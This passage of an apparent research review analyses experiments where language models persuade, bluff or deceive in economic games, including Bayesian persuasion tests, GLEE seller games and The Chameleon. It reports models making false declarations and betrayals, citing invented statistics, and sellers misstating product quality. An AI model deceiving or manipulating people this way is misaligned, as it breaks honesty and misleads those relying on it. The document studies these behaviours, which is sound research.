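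The models made false declarations even without permission to do so, and made them more often with it. Bhandary and colleagues found that permission mainly led to more bluffs and diversions, and to few additional direct betrayals. Declarations reduced the risk of extinction without suppressing conflict. Players depleted the biosphere less when they could see their neighbours' records and the biosphere's current level.

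These findings are hard to compare with equilibrium. False declarations can be part of an equilibrium, as they are half the time in Matching Pennies, but this game has no comparable benchmark. The experimenters also told the models, falsely, that green energy regenerates the biosphere, so even an equilibrium computed from the real rules would apply to a different game from the one described to them.

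## Persuading model receivers: tests of Bayesian persuasion

A roofer who agrees to an inspection before seeing the roof has more influence than one who only talks, because the homeowner will hear the result whatever it is. The senders in the previous experiments could not make this kind of commitment. Bayesian persuasion is the theory of senders who can commit, and two groups of researchers have used it to study language models. In the first experiment, models argue for a claim in front of another model. In the second, a model chooses a rule that links states to messages, and a program then applies it.

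### Arguing for a claim

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, took claims from four collections of human argument: a set of controversial claims from the AI company Anthropic, the site debate.org, the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and Perspectrum, a dataset from debate websites. One claim is that compulsory seat belts are hypocritical while smoking remains legal. The sender always argues for the claim. The receiver, a small open model (Llama-3.1-8B), rates its support from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support) before and after reading the sender's argument. It can also ask questions, which the sender may answer if there are three rounds.

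The main text gives the number of claims as 475, but an appendix gives 375. The table shows the average change in the receiver's score.

| Sender | Gain in one round | Gain in three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |

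Cheng and You describe DeepSeek-R1's gains as 3.29 and 18.14 percent of the scale. They divided by 7, but a scale from 1 to 7 spans 6 points, so the figures should be 3.8 and 21 percent. The table has no margins of error. If scores typically moved by about a point in either direction, the margin of error for an average over 475 claims would be roughly 0.09, so the true gains after one round could be zero in most cases.

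To check that the receiver behaved sensibly, Cheng and You asked 45 people to judge 149 three-round transcripts with DeepSeek-R1 as the sender. The annotators found the direction of the receiver's change reasonable in 77 percent of first rounds and 85 percent of third rounds. On a seven-point scale of how reasonable the size of the change was, average ratings ranged from 4.8 to 5.1. So the receiver's replies usually look plausible to people. But the theory restricts how often the receiver moves towards the sender overall, and an annotator who reads one transcript at a time can't judge that.

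### What the sender commits to

Cheng and You conclude that the stronger models' behaviour matches the theory. In the theory, though, the sender chooses a rule before learning the state. Cheng and You show the sender the realised state in training, and in the evaluation prompt they tell it that it knows the truth or has evidence about it. They then assign it to argue for the claim. The sender never states a rule, and nothing would force it to follow one. Hasani Balyani and colleagues chose cheap talk for their benchmark because AI advisers usually speak after seeing the relevant facts and can't commit to a policy that others can verify.

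In pure cheap talk, this sender would gain nothing in equilibrium. Like a prosecutor who can't commit, it has the same preferred outcome whatever the truth is, so a rational receiver would have no reason to raise its score.

Arguments differ from cheap talk because the receiver can judge whether the reasoning holds, and may recognise a fact when reminded of it. The game is therefore partly a disclosure game, but only for facts the receiver can check. In one published transcript, DeepSeek-R1 cites sentencing statistics, a 2017 university study and a percentage of landlords who face no penalty for evictions, none of which the receiver can look up. *Verification Required* (2026) points out that this line of work leaves out explicit evidence and any mechanism for verifying it.

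A single argument also can't show which rule a sender is following. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) proves that, for almost all payoffs, a sender benefits from commitment exactly when its best rule involves randomizing. The prosecutor's best investigation randomizes when the defendant is innocent. To detect such a rule in a language model, an experimenter would need to put the model in the same state many times and count how often it sends each message, including those that hurt its case. Cheng and You instruct their senders to argue only one side.

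### Why the average gain should be close to zero

Bayes plausibility gives a direct test of the average gains. Let $\mu_0$ be the receiver's initial belief that the claim is true and $\mu_m$ its belief after message $m$. Suppose its score is linear in belief, $s(\mu)=1+6\mu$, so that certainty that the claim is false gives a 1 and certainty that it is true gives a 7. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_m]=\sum_m \Pr(m)\Pr(\text{true}\mid m)=\Pr(\text{true})=\mu_0$$

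$$\mathbb{E}[s(\mu_m)]-s(\mu_0)=6\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\mu_m]-\mu_0\big)=0$$

A Bayesian receiver's score can rise after a good argument, but it must fall often enough after weak ones that the average change is zero. This holds for any number of rounds and however skilled the sender is.

The sender can gain something because the receiver has to report a whole number. Suppose the receiver reports the whole number nearest to $1+6\mu$, which minimizes the expected squared distance from the correct end of the scale. At a belief of 50 percent, it reports a 4. A sender with commitment could choose a rule that leaves the belief at 41.7 percent or 58.3 percent with equal probability. These beliefs correspond to 3.5 and 4.5, which round up to 4 and 5 if the receiver resolves ties in the sender's favour. The average score rises to 4.5 while the average belief stays at 50 percent. The same method gives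 the largest possible gain from any starting belief.

| Starting belief | Score before rounding | Reported score | Highest possible average afterwards | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 55% | 4.3 | 4 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| 60% | 4.6 | 5 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| 90% | 6.4 | 6 | 6.9 | 0.9 |
| 95% | 6.7 | 7 | 7.0 | 0 |

The gain can never exceed 1, and if starting beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, it averages at most 0.46. All the one-round gains fit comfortably within that limit, as do the three-round gains of the four weakest senders. GPT-4o's 0.62 is above the average limit, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 1.04 and DeepSeek-R1's 1.27 exceed even the absolute maximum. At least 0.27 of DeepSeek-R1's gain therefore can't come from rounding, and with evenly spread beliefs the unexplained part is about 0.8. These are generous allowances,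 since they assume a sender who commits to the best possible rule for each claim. (When Cheng and You tried Mistral-7B as the receiver, DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.48 in a single round.)

The limit depends on steps of equal width. A receiver that jumped from 1 to 7 when its belief reached 50 percent would behave like Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, and a committed sender facing a starting belief of 30 percent could gain 3.6 points. Llama-3.1-8B doesn't seem to use the scale this way. In the published examples, it starts out neutral and moves to a 4 or a 6.

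A gain above the limit still doesn't prove that the receiver reasons badly from the message, because its starting score may be wrong. In one example, the receiver's response to the claim that ice melts when sufficiently heated is "somewhat neutral". If the receiver starts at 4 on every claim but 71 percent of the claims are true, a sender who made the truth completely clear would raise the average to 5.26, almost the same gain as DeepSeek-R1's. The instructions could also mislead the receiver. According to its prompt, the sender wants to influence it but "still uses the information objectively", so a receiver that believed this would have reason to accept invented statistics.

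An additional condition in which the sender argues *against* the same claims would help distinguish two explanations. If the receiver starts too low on true claims but draws sound conclusions from what it reads, its average score should still rise, or at least not fall, because a poor case against a true claim is evidence in its favour. If the receiver instead follows whoever is speaking, its average score should fall by about as much as it rose when the sender argued for the claims. Debate datasets already contain arguments on both sides, so this condition would be easy to add.

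Other evidence also suggests that the receiver is a poor stand-in for a Bayesian. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared models' beliefs after seeing evidence from historical London trials with computed Bayesian beliefs. The correlation was moderate for large models and weaker for small ones. In one condition, the prompt described Bayesian updating and the first round contained the evidence most favourable to either the prosecution or the defence. GPT-5 convicted in 87 percent of cases after the prosecution evidence and 22 percent after the defence evidence. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 47 and 31 percent, so it responded much less to the difference in evidence.

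He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested a related consequence of Bayesian updating: nobody should be able to predict the direction of a belief change from the starting belief. They asked models about forecasting questions, r/ChangeMyView posts and the acceptance of academic papers, had another model rate the beliefs expressed before and after reasoning, and fitted a line:

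$$\mu_{\text{after}}-\mu_{\text{before}}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\mu_{\text{before}}+\text{error}$$

For a Bayesian, the slope $\beta_1$ is zero. The slopes were widely positive, so models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned, including when they debated copies of themselves. The slope would not detect a receiver that added the same amount to every belief, because that receiver's slope would also be zero. Cheng and You's average gain would detect that receiver, but not one that exaggerated equally in both directions. Reporting both measures would reveal both errors.

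### Starting beliefs and varied messages

Cheng and You found that the gain depends on the receiver's initial belief in the claim, which they measured as the probability it assigned to "yes" in a prompt containing the claim. Gains were generally larger at medium to high probabilities. They see this as a close match with the theory, in which persuasion helps most at intermediate beliefs because a receiver that is nearly certain the claim is false is hard to persuade, and one that already supports it can't become much more supportive.

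Senders gained less at the low end of this pattern, which fits the theory, because an unfavourable starting belief limits what even a committed sender can achieve. The high end fits less well, because the theory predicts that the gain shrinks as the receiver approaches full support. A likely reason is that the probability of "yes" and the reported score measure different things. If a receiver considers a claim probably true but politely reports a neutral score, that score has plenty of room to rise, and the sender only has to get the receiver to report what it already believed. The positive slopes in *Martingale Score* would produce a similar pattern even without a strategic sender.

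The prediction about intermediate beliefs also comes from games with a single threshold, such as the judge's choice to convict or acquit. With seven equal steps, the largest possible gain rises and falls within every step, as it does between 50 and 60 percent in the table above. A better test would use the receiver's distance from the next step. For example, Bayesian persuasion predicts that senders gain more when the receiver's belief is 55 percent than when it is 60 percent, while a theory in which any good argument adds a little support predicts almost no difference.

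Cheng and You also present evidence on how much information the messages carry, which they define as the mutual information between the message and the state, given the conversation so far. Hasani Balyani and colleagues calculated the same kind of quantity for reported numbers, but it is hard to calculate for free text, so Cheng and You used the semantic similarity of messages instead. Larger models' messages became less similar to one another as the conversation went on, which they interpreted as more adaptive disclosure.

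Varied messages can be completely uninformative. A sender that picked at random from a hundred arguments, whether or not the claim was true, would score low on similarity and reveal nothing about whether the claim was true. Very similar messages, such as "the test was positive" and "the test was negative", can reveal everything. The state is also unclear. An appendix treats the claim itself as the state, but the receiver has already read the claim, so it learns nothing new about the state from the message. The similarity result shows that larger models repeat themselves less, which may well make them more persuasive. Measuring disclosure would require giving the sender a private fact and checking how well someone could recover it from the message.

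The theory of persuasion over time doesn't explain the benefit of extra rounds either. Cheng and You cite a model by the economist Jeffrey Ely in which the state changes at a random moment and the sender can gain by delaying the news. But the truth of a claim about seat belts doesn't change between rounds. When the state is fixed and only the receiver's final opinion counts, a committed sender could achieve as much with one message as with three, unless the receiver's questions revealed something useful about the receiver. Yet DeepSeek-R1 gained more than five times as much in three rounds as in one. The questions may have helped, and so may repetition.

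### Choosing a rule and being held to it

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Information Bargaining*, gave models a persuasion game with actual commitment and a known best answer. In one version, a third of students are excellent and the rest are weak. A professor grades them, and a recruiter who sees only the grade decides whether to hire each one. The professor earns 1 for every student hired. The recruiter earns 1 for hiring an excellent student and loses 1 for hiring a weak one. Suppose the professor recommends every excellent student and a share $\eta$ of the weak ones, with $\eta$ no higher than one half. The recruiter does best to follow the recommendations, and the average payoffs per student are

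$$\text{professor: }\frac{1+2\eta}{3}\qquad\qquad\text{recruiter: }\frac{1-2\eta}{3}$$

If the professor is fully honest, the professor and the recruiter each get 1/3. The professor does best at $\eta=1/2$, where the professor gets 2/3 and the recruiter gets 0. In the experiment, the sender announces two probabilities, one for each kind of student. A program then draws the states and sends messages using those probabilities, so the sender can't deviate from them after learning the state.

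OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came very close to the optimum. In a published run of the purely mathematical version, it calculated when the receiver would follow its message. Its strategy was to always send the favourable message in the good state and to send it with probability 0.499 in the bad state, for an expected payoff of 0.666. It kept that probability just below one half so that the receiver would strictly prefer to follow the message.

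The next table shows the results of 12 runs in each setting, with o3 playing both roles. The *proposer* is the player who makes the first offer, and each payoff is for the player who made the last offer. The three values are for the mathematical version, the grading story and a version about selling products.

| Setting | Predicted payoff | Average payoff | Runs ending in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
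| One-shot, sender proposes | 0.67 | 0.61, 0.55, 0.55 | 92%, 83%, 83% |
| One-shot, coin flip picks the proposer, same roles if they meet again | 0.67 | 0.52, 0.39, 0.53 | 100%, 92%, 100% |
| Long-term, sender always proposes | 0.67 | 0.66, 0.64, 0.66 | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Long-term, coin flip, then proposers alternate | 0.33 | 0.49, 0.47, 0.36 | 100%, 100%, 100% |

In the first row, the shortfall comes from the receiver, which sometimes refused the sender's nearly perfect rule. If the sender earned 0.67 in every run that ended in agreement and nothing in the others, the averages would be 0.61, 0.56 and 0.56, almost exactly the observed values. The receiver loses practically nothing by refusing, because the sender's best rule leaves it with almost nothing to gain. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent judge convicts, but in these runs the nearly indifferent receiver didn't always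 accept.

The prediction in the second row is probably wrong. If the coin flip makes the receiver the proposer, the most it can demand is full honesty, which yields a payoff of 1/3. With each player proposing half the time, the average payoff should be about 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.17. In the two versions where all runs ended in agreement, the averages were 0.52 and 0.53, both with a standard deviation of 0.17. Two skilled players would produce these results, even though the averages fall short of the optimum.

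This is strong evidence that o3 can solve a persuasion game, but it covers only one problem. All three versions have the same solution, and the mathematical prompt gives both players' expected payoffs as formulas. The grading story is also a standard example in the persuasion literature, so the answer may have been in o3's training data. Varying the share of good states would test this. If 20 percent of students were excellent, for instance, the best rule would recommend only a quarter of the weak ones.

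### Selecting the models that agree with theory

Lin and colleagues used models as equilibrium solvers to test their argument that much of the sender's power in persuasion comes from making the first offer, so long-term persuasion should resemble bargaining. Long-term persuasion has no accepted solution, so they first screened five models on games with known solutions. Of their 87 settings, 62 have a known solution. The table shows how close each model's payoffs came to those solutions.

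| Model | Correlation with known solutions | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | no |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.36 | no |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.49 | no |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.85 | yes |
| o3 | 0.89 | yes |

The two models that passed are the only reasoning models among the five. In the remaining long-term persuasion settings, the payoffs of o3 and DeepSeek-R1 each correlated with the bargaining prediction at about 0.94 or slightly less, which Lin and colleagues take as support for their idea.

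Of the screening's 62 settings with known solutions, 56 are bargaining games, such as splitting 100 coins, and only six are persuasion games. All six have the same listed solution, 2/3, so a correlation can't be calculated for them separately. A correlation also doesn't detect consistent errors in size. A model that earned exactly half the predicted payoff in every setting would still have a correlation of 1.

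Keeping only the models that agree with theory is reasonable if they are to serve as calculators, but it makes the final result weak evidence of how language models in general behave. Three of the five models failed the screening, which is more informative about whether models play equilibrium. The selection also favoured the conclusion, because the 56 bargaining games included some where alternating offers lead to an even split. The two models that passed therefore already tended to produce the pattern Lin and colleagues hoped to find in persuasion.

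Another problem with the long-term comparison is that the sender always made the first offer when the roles were fixed, but a coin flip decided who made it when they alternated. The coin flip alone should lower the proposer's average payoff from 0.67 to 0.5, since a receiver who proposes can get only 1/3. For o3, the average fell from 0.65 to 0.44, so most of the drop would be expected even if alternating offers had no effect. The high correlation obscures this, because the prediction takes only two values, 1/3 and 2/3, so any clear drop between the two conditions produces a correlation near 1.

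### Stating a rule that nothing enforces

Outside a laboratory, there is rarely a program to make a model keep its commitments. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) deals with this by writing the sender's rule into the receiver's prompt. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead had the sender describe its own rule in the message. A car seller might tell the buyer to assume that, if the car is bad, there is an 80 percent chance the seller is lying about it.

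In 100 test scenarios, with the players' payoffs included in the prompts, strong senders were more persuasive when they stated a rule and showed the calculation. Receivers accepted 98 percent of the proposals GPT-5 made this way, compared with 63 percent when it used simple persuasion and 61 percent when it used rhetorical techniques. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the figures were 98, 58 and 56 percent. The much smaller Qwen3-0.6B did slightly worse with the calculation (51 percent) than with simple persuasion (55 percent), but it reached 71 percent when it stated the rule in everyday language. After He, Liu and colleagues trained it on successful examples, its acceptance rate with the calculation rose to 95 percent.

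In theory, the buyer should ignore the seller's stated rule because it is cheap talk, meaning that nothing binds the seller to follow it. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 45 percent chance that the car is good and will buy at 50 percent or more. If sellers followed the rule and called bad cars good only 80 percent of the time, hearing "good" would raise the buyer's belief to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.8 × 0.55), or about 51 percent, and the buyer would buy. But a seller who has a bad car and expects to be believed will call it good every time. The buyer then learns nothing from the word "good", the belief stays at 45 percent, and there is no sale.

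Even under an enforceable rule, 11 percent of these buyers would be told the car was bad and would not buy it. An acceptance rate of 98 percent therefore fits Bayesian persuasion only if most receivers were nearly willing to accept from the start, or if the test mostly used favourable messages. He, Liu and colleagues report that the improvement comes from Bayesian reasoning, not the message's format. If so, the receivers calculated correctly but trusted the numbers the seller gave them.

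## Choosing which true facts to reveal

The car sellers who stated their own rule could make up the numbers they quoted, but a sender in a disclosure game can only choose which true facts to show. If the homeowner knows which photographs the roofer holds, and the roofer may show any number of them, unravelling leads the roofer to show them all. If the roofer has seven photographs but may show only one, that photograph can't prove that the roof is badly worn, because a sound roof may also have a single bad spot.

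A sender can reveal only part of the truth in equilibrium. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses disclosure games in which almost any outcome that a committed sender could achieve is also an equilibrium outcome, including ones where the sender reveals little or nothing. Withholding facts therefore does not by itself show that a model departs from theory, so each experiment needs its own standard.

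### The hotel-review game

Apel, Erev and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Decisions in Language Based Persuasion Games*, had pairs of people play a ten-round game, mainly to collect data for predicting human choices. One player is an expert who tries to sell the other, a traveller, a stay at a new hotel each round. The expert sees seven real Booking.com reviews of the hotel with their scores out of 10, and sends the traveller one review without its score. The traveller then either accepts the hotel or stays at home. Finally, a computer draws one of the seven scores at random and shows it to both players.

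The expert earns 1 point for each hotel the traveller accepts. The traveller earns the drawn score minus 8 for accepting a hotel and nothing for staying at home. The ten hotels in the main experiment had an average score of 8.01, so a traveller who accepted all of them would roughly break even. Six had an average above 8, and a traveller who knew the averages would accept only those six.

Always sending the best review seems to be a poor long-run strategy. Suppose one hotel averages 9 and another averages 7, but each has a review that scored 10. An expert who sends that review both times makes the hotels look the same, and a traveller who books both gains about as much on one as they lose on the other. Raifer, Rotman and colleagues (2021), in *Designing an Automatic Agent for Repeated Language based Persuasion Games*, say that the expert should do well for a few rounds, until the traveller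 realises that the reviews are unreliable. An expert who always sends the median review keeps the traveller's trust but rarely persuades them to book a mediocre hotel.

With these hotels, though, a traveller who has lost all trust in the expert still has no strong reason to stop accepting, because the average hotel is worth its price. Apel and colleagues worked out an equilibrium for a simplified version in which neither player reacts to earlier rounds. The expert sends a review that scored above 8 whenever the hotel has one, and the traveller accepts every hotel with such a review. Nine of the ten hotels have one. Rejecting the tenth raises the average value of the hotels the traveller accepts, so the traveller comes out slightly ahead.

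In the 408 pairs of the main experiment, human travellers accepted 7.18 hotels on average, more than the six a fully informed traveller would accept and fewer than the nine accepted in the equilibrium. They were more likely to accept when the review they saw had a higher hidden score, so they learned something about quality from the text.

Apel and colleagues took the score closest to the hotel's average as the honest choice. They measured exaggeration as how far the expert moved from that score towards the top score, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If the honest choice is 8 and the top score is 10, sending a review that scored 9 counts as 0.5. Exaggeration rose over the ten rounds and acceptance fell slowly. Travellers may have lost trust, or they may have become better at reading reviews.

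However, travellers were more likely to accept the next hotel after a low draw than after a high one, perhaps to win back what they had lost. An expert therefore risks little by overselling to such travellers.

In a smaller experiment with 60 pairs, experts saw and sent only scores. They were less willing to send a score above 8 for two poor hotels, and travellers were more willing to accept hotels with low scores. Apel and colleagues conclude that language brings play closer to the equilibrium. The experts seem to have been influenced by reading the reviews rather than by sending them. In another version, experts read the reviews but could send only a score, and about 85 percent still chose one above 8 for the two poor hotels, almost the same share as when they sent text.

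### Testing the best-review rule

Raifer and colleagues built an automated expert for this game, a search program that predates chat models and predicted how the traveller would respond to each review. In simulations, the simple rule that came closest to matching it was always sending the best review, which sold an average of 6.89 hotels across six kinds of simulated traveller. Always sending the median review sold 6.45. The median rule sold more than the best-review rule only with the most sceptical travellers, by 4.66 hotels to 4.46. Simulated travellers earned most from the median rule and from a rule that sent the best review for good hotels and the worst for poor ones.

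The researchers then tested the program and the best-review rule, each on 100 people. Travellers accepted an average of 8.03 hotels from the best-review rule and 7.44 from the program. Half of those facing the best-review rule accepted nine or ten hotels, compared with 30 percent of those facing the program. So trust did not collapse within ten rounds, at least not enough to reduce the expert's sales.

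More surprisingly, travellers also earned more from the best-review rule, 2.21 points against 1.03. Payoffs depend on random draws, so this difference could be chance, but it also has a plausible explanation. Five of the six good hotels in this test had a review with a perfect score, so a perfect review was a fairly good sign. An expert who always sends the best review exaggerates by a fixed rule, which a calibrated traveller can learn to correct for, much as the decoder of Hasani Balyani and colleagues learned to subtract a constant. The program chose its reviews to suit the traveller and the moment, which made them harder to interpret.

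### Sellers whose claims buyers can't check

The same research group later put language models in the seller's role, but without the genuine reviews. In *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of economic games played in ordinary language, 13 models played about 13,500 persuasion games. The seller learns whether a product is good or bad and sends a message, and the buyer decides whether to buy at a fixed price. The seller earns the same from every sale. The seller can lie, so this is cheap talk, not disclosure. But the buyer learns the product's quality after each of the 20 rounds, so a seller who values a good reputation might not need to lie.

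In one version, a product costs \$100 and is worth \$120 to the buyer if it is good and nothing if it is bad. A third of the products are good. A buyer with no information expects to receive \$40 of value for \$100, and never buys. If the seller were always honest and the buyer believed it, the seller would sell a third of the products. A seller who could commit to a rule would also recommend a share $q$ of the bad ones, up to the point where the buyer only just breaks even:

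$$\tfrac13\times 20=\tfrac23\times q\times 100\quad\Rightarrow\quad q=0.1$$

That would raise sales to 40 percent. Without commitment, a single round has only a babbling equilibrium, in which the seller sells nothing. Reputation can sometimes replace commitment, but here the players know there are 20 rounds. In theory, a known last round rules out honesty, just as it rules out cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

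The games used 15 combinations of the starting odds and the value of a good product. An uninformed buyer should never buy in six of these, should always buy in six others, and is indifferent in the other three. In the first group, a seller needs the buyer's trust to make a sale. In the second, it would lose sales by admitting that a product is bad. Averages over all the games mix these opposite incentives.

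Shapira and colleagues do not report how often sellers told the truth. They report the share of good products that buyers bought, which they call efficiency, and the share of bad products that buyers refused, which they call fairness. Together these show how well purchases followed quality:

$$\Pr(\text{buy}\mid\text{good})-\Pr(\text{buy}\mid\text{bad})=\text{efficiency}+\text{fairness}-1$$

This gap is zero under babbling, because a purchase can depend on the product's quality only through the message. The table shows how much the gap changes, in percentage points, from the setting with the highest efficiency and fairness. A repeat buyer sees the whole history, while one-time buyers see only how often earlier buyers bought and how often they bought a bad product.

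| Messages | Buyer | Seller knows what a good product is worth to the buyer | Seller doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, two options | Repeat | 0 (reference) | −16.6 |
| Fixed, two options | One-time | −6.4 | −17.5 |
| Free text | Repeat | −26.3 | −27.8 |
| Free text | One-time | −47.4 | −44.6 |

Shapira and colleagues report only these changes, not the gap itself. But the gap in the reference setting must have been at least about 47 points, because otherwise one-time buyers reading free text would have bought bad products more often than good ones. So with simple messages and a repeat buyer, the model sellers revealed far more than they would in a babbling equilibrium, and buyers used the information.

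Buyers bought fewer good products and more bad ones when sellers used free text. Shapira and colleagues suggest that free language adds noise when there is a fact to report. Sellers may also have praised bad products more readily when they could choose their own words, or buyers may have misread honest descriptions. Counting the false messages would show which explanation is correct.

Repeat buyers did better than one-time buyers, mostly when the messages were free text. This looks like an effect of reputation, but repeat buyers also had more messages to read. A buyer who has seen what a seller wrote about earlier good and bad products can learn how that seller describes each kind, even if reputation doesn't affect what the seller writes. Giving one-time buyers the seller's full history would separate the two effects.

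People outperformed every model as both sellers and buyers. Human sellers scored 20.5 points above the reference model on the benchmark's measure of earnings, while the best model seller scored 6.3 points above it. But people played only against Gemini 1.5 Flash, so some of their advantage may come from facing that opponent.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied honesty in a simulated market where GPT-4o played all the buyers and sellers. Sellers chose the quality they produced and the quality they advertised, and buyers' ratings appeared only after a delay. With ratings alone, sellers misstated quality. They deceived buyers less when they could back a claim with a deposit that a buyer could win by proving the claim false.

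A seller who advertises high quality and delivers low quality saves the difference in production cost. If buyers challenge a share $c$ of such sales, the seller loses $c$ times the deposit per sale on average, so lying is unprofitable once that loss exceeds the saving. The deposit gives buyers a way to check the claim, which moves the market from cheap talk towards disclosure. The results come from a single, old model.

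### A clue that the opponent also hears

In the party game The Chameleon, everyone sees a list of words, and every player except one, the chameleon, knows which of them is the secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is. If they pick the right player, the chameleon can still win by guessing the secret word. The informed players therefore have to show each other that they know the word without revealing it to the chameleon. They don't need to lie, and a misleading clue could make them look like the chameleon.

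Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, calculated how well different strategies can do. In the simplest, the informed players give clues unrelated to the secret and ignore the clues when voting. With four players and 16 words, the vote identifies the chameleon a quarter of the time, and the chameleon then guesses the secret wrong 15 times in 16, so the informed players win 23 percent of games.

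Strategies that ignore earlier clues also have proven limits. If the clues are almost the same whatever the secret is, the informed players can't win much more often than one game in $N$, where $N$ is the number of players, because the vote is close to a guess. If the clues differ clearly from one secret to another, the informed players' chance of winning shrinks exponentially as players are added, because the chameleon can infer the secret from the clues.

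A better strategy is to reveal a little at a time. With four players and 15 words, the informed players can agree on a code in which each clue rules out three more words. The chameleon has to choose three words without knowing the secret one, and is exposed if it rules that word out. The chance of this is 1/5 if the chameleon speaks first, 1/4 if second, 1/3 if third and 1/2 if last, or 32 percent on average. If no clue rules out the secret word, everyone votes for the first speaker, which catches the chameleon in another 20 percent of games. A caught chameleon has three words left to choose from and guesses wrong two thirds of the time, so the informed players win about 35 percent of games.

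The models played 100 games in each setting, with four players and 16 words. In the games below, the same model played every role.

| Model | Informed players won | Vote found the chameleon | Chameleon then guessed the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% | 64% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2% | 58% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 66% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 57% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6% | 44% | 86% |
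| Qwen3 32B | 11% | 38% | 71% |

The 35 percent is a demanding target because the models had not agreed on a code. Players could reach 23 percent without any agreement by giving meaningless clues and voting at random, but every model fell well short of that. The models' clues helped the vote find the chameleon more often than the 25 percent expected by chance, but they gave the chameleon much more help in guessing the secret. In a separate test with GPT-4.1, the chameleon guessed the secret about 85 percent of the time from the first informed player's clue alone, and later clues added little.

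Making the models more secretive was difficult. Karabag and colleagues told two open models, Llama and Qwen, to be as cryptic as possible, but this changed their win rates by only a point or two. They then tried steering, which alters a model's internal activity directly. They compared the activity of a model told to reveal little with that of a model told to reveal much, then shifted the activity toward the secretive pattern while the model chose its clue.

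With steering, the Llama chameleon guessed correctly 48 percent of the time, down from 86. But Llama's clues had also become vague for the informed players, and their vote found the chameleon in 21 percent of games, no better than chance. Their win rate rose only from 6 to 11 percent. For Qwen, the vote found the chameleon as often as before, and the win rate rose from 11 to 18 percent. With 100 games each, either increase could be due to chance.

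### Facts that move one particular listener

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces MindGames, a game in which a persuader loses by revealing either nothing or everything. The persuader wants a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as how fast AI develops and how much the public trusts it, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine and the target knows five. The software prevents the persuader from stating anything false.

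Suppose the persuader wants proposal A, and the target dislikes fast development, likes public trust and currently prefers C. If the persuader reveals that A slows development and C speeds it up, the target switches to A. If the persuader also reveals that B slows development and raises public trust, the target switches to B. In every game, two of the four facts the target is missing help the persuader, and a target that knows all four chooses a proposal the persuader doesn't want.

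Someone who stated six facts at random, possibly with repeats, would win about 7.5 percent of the time. That is the chance of stating both helpful facts and neither of the two harmful ones:

$$\left(\tfrac79\right)^6-2\left(\tfrac69\right)^6+\left(\tfrac59\right)^6\approx 0.075$$

The first term is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the other two remove the cases where a helpful fact is missing.

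The target is a program that answers questions truthfully but volunteers nothing. It takes each fact at face value and infers nothing from what the persuader leaves out, so unravelling can't begin. The persuader can see what the target knows and wants in half of the conditions, and has to ask in the other half. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with OpenAI's o3 and then replaced the program with people. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

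| Target | Target's knowledge and preferences | Human persuaders | o1-preview | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Shown | 22% | 78% | 65% |
| Program | Hidden | 29% | 10% or 18% | 6% |
| Person with assigned preferences | Shown | 35% | – | 66% |
| Person with assigned preferences | Hidden | 34% | – | 51% |
| Person with their own preferences | Shown | 54% | – | 94% |
| Person with their own preferences | Hidden | 37% | – | 43% |

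(The 2025 paper gives two differences for o1-preview that imply different success rates in the hidden condition. Neither o1-preview nor o3 did significantly better there than the 10 percent that the researchers allowed for chance.)

When the models could see the program's preferences, they picked the right facts about three times as often as people did. Their advantage disappeared when they had to discover the preferences themselves. In its first message, o1-preview stated 2.3 facts on average, while people stated 0.5 and asked more questions. Over a whole game with hidden preferences, o3 stated 5.3 facts and people stated 2.5.

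Moore and colleagues interpret this as a lack of causal understanding of other minds. But their own variations suggest that much of o1-preview's failure came from not asking, since it could use the answers once it had them. When it had to choose between asking and telling at every turn, it won 80 percent of hidden games, about the same share as when it could see the preferences. It won 60 percent when its prompt included a complete successful game. Each variation had only 20 games, but the improvements are large. DeepSeek-R1 improved only when it had to choose between asking and telling, and the models that don't reason before answering improved in neither variation, even when they asked more.

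Both people and o3 persuaded human targets more easily than the program. If two proposals looked equally good, the program kept its first choice, whereas a person could choose the one the persuader wanted. Human targets also volunteered what they cared about, so persuaders had less need to ask. Given the same facts, the program would have chosen o3's proposal in only 2 percent of the hidden games with assigned preferences. In those games, o3's lead over human persuaders was small enough to be due to chance. The comparisons from games where targets used their own preferences are even less precise, because only 23 hidden games and 18 shown games with o3 remained after exclusions.

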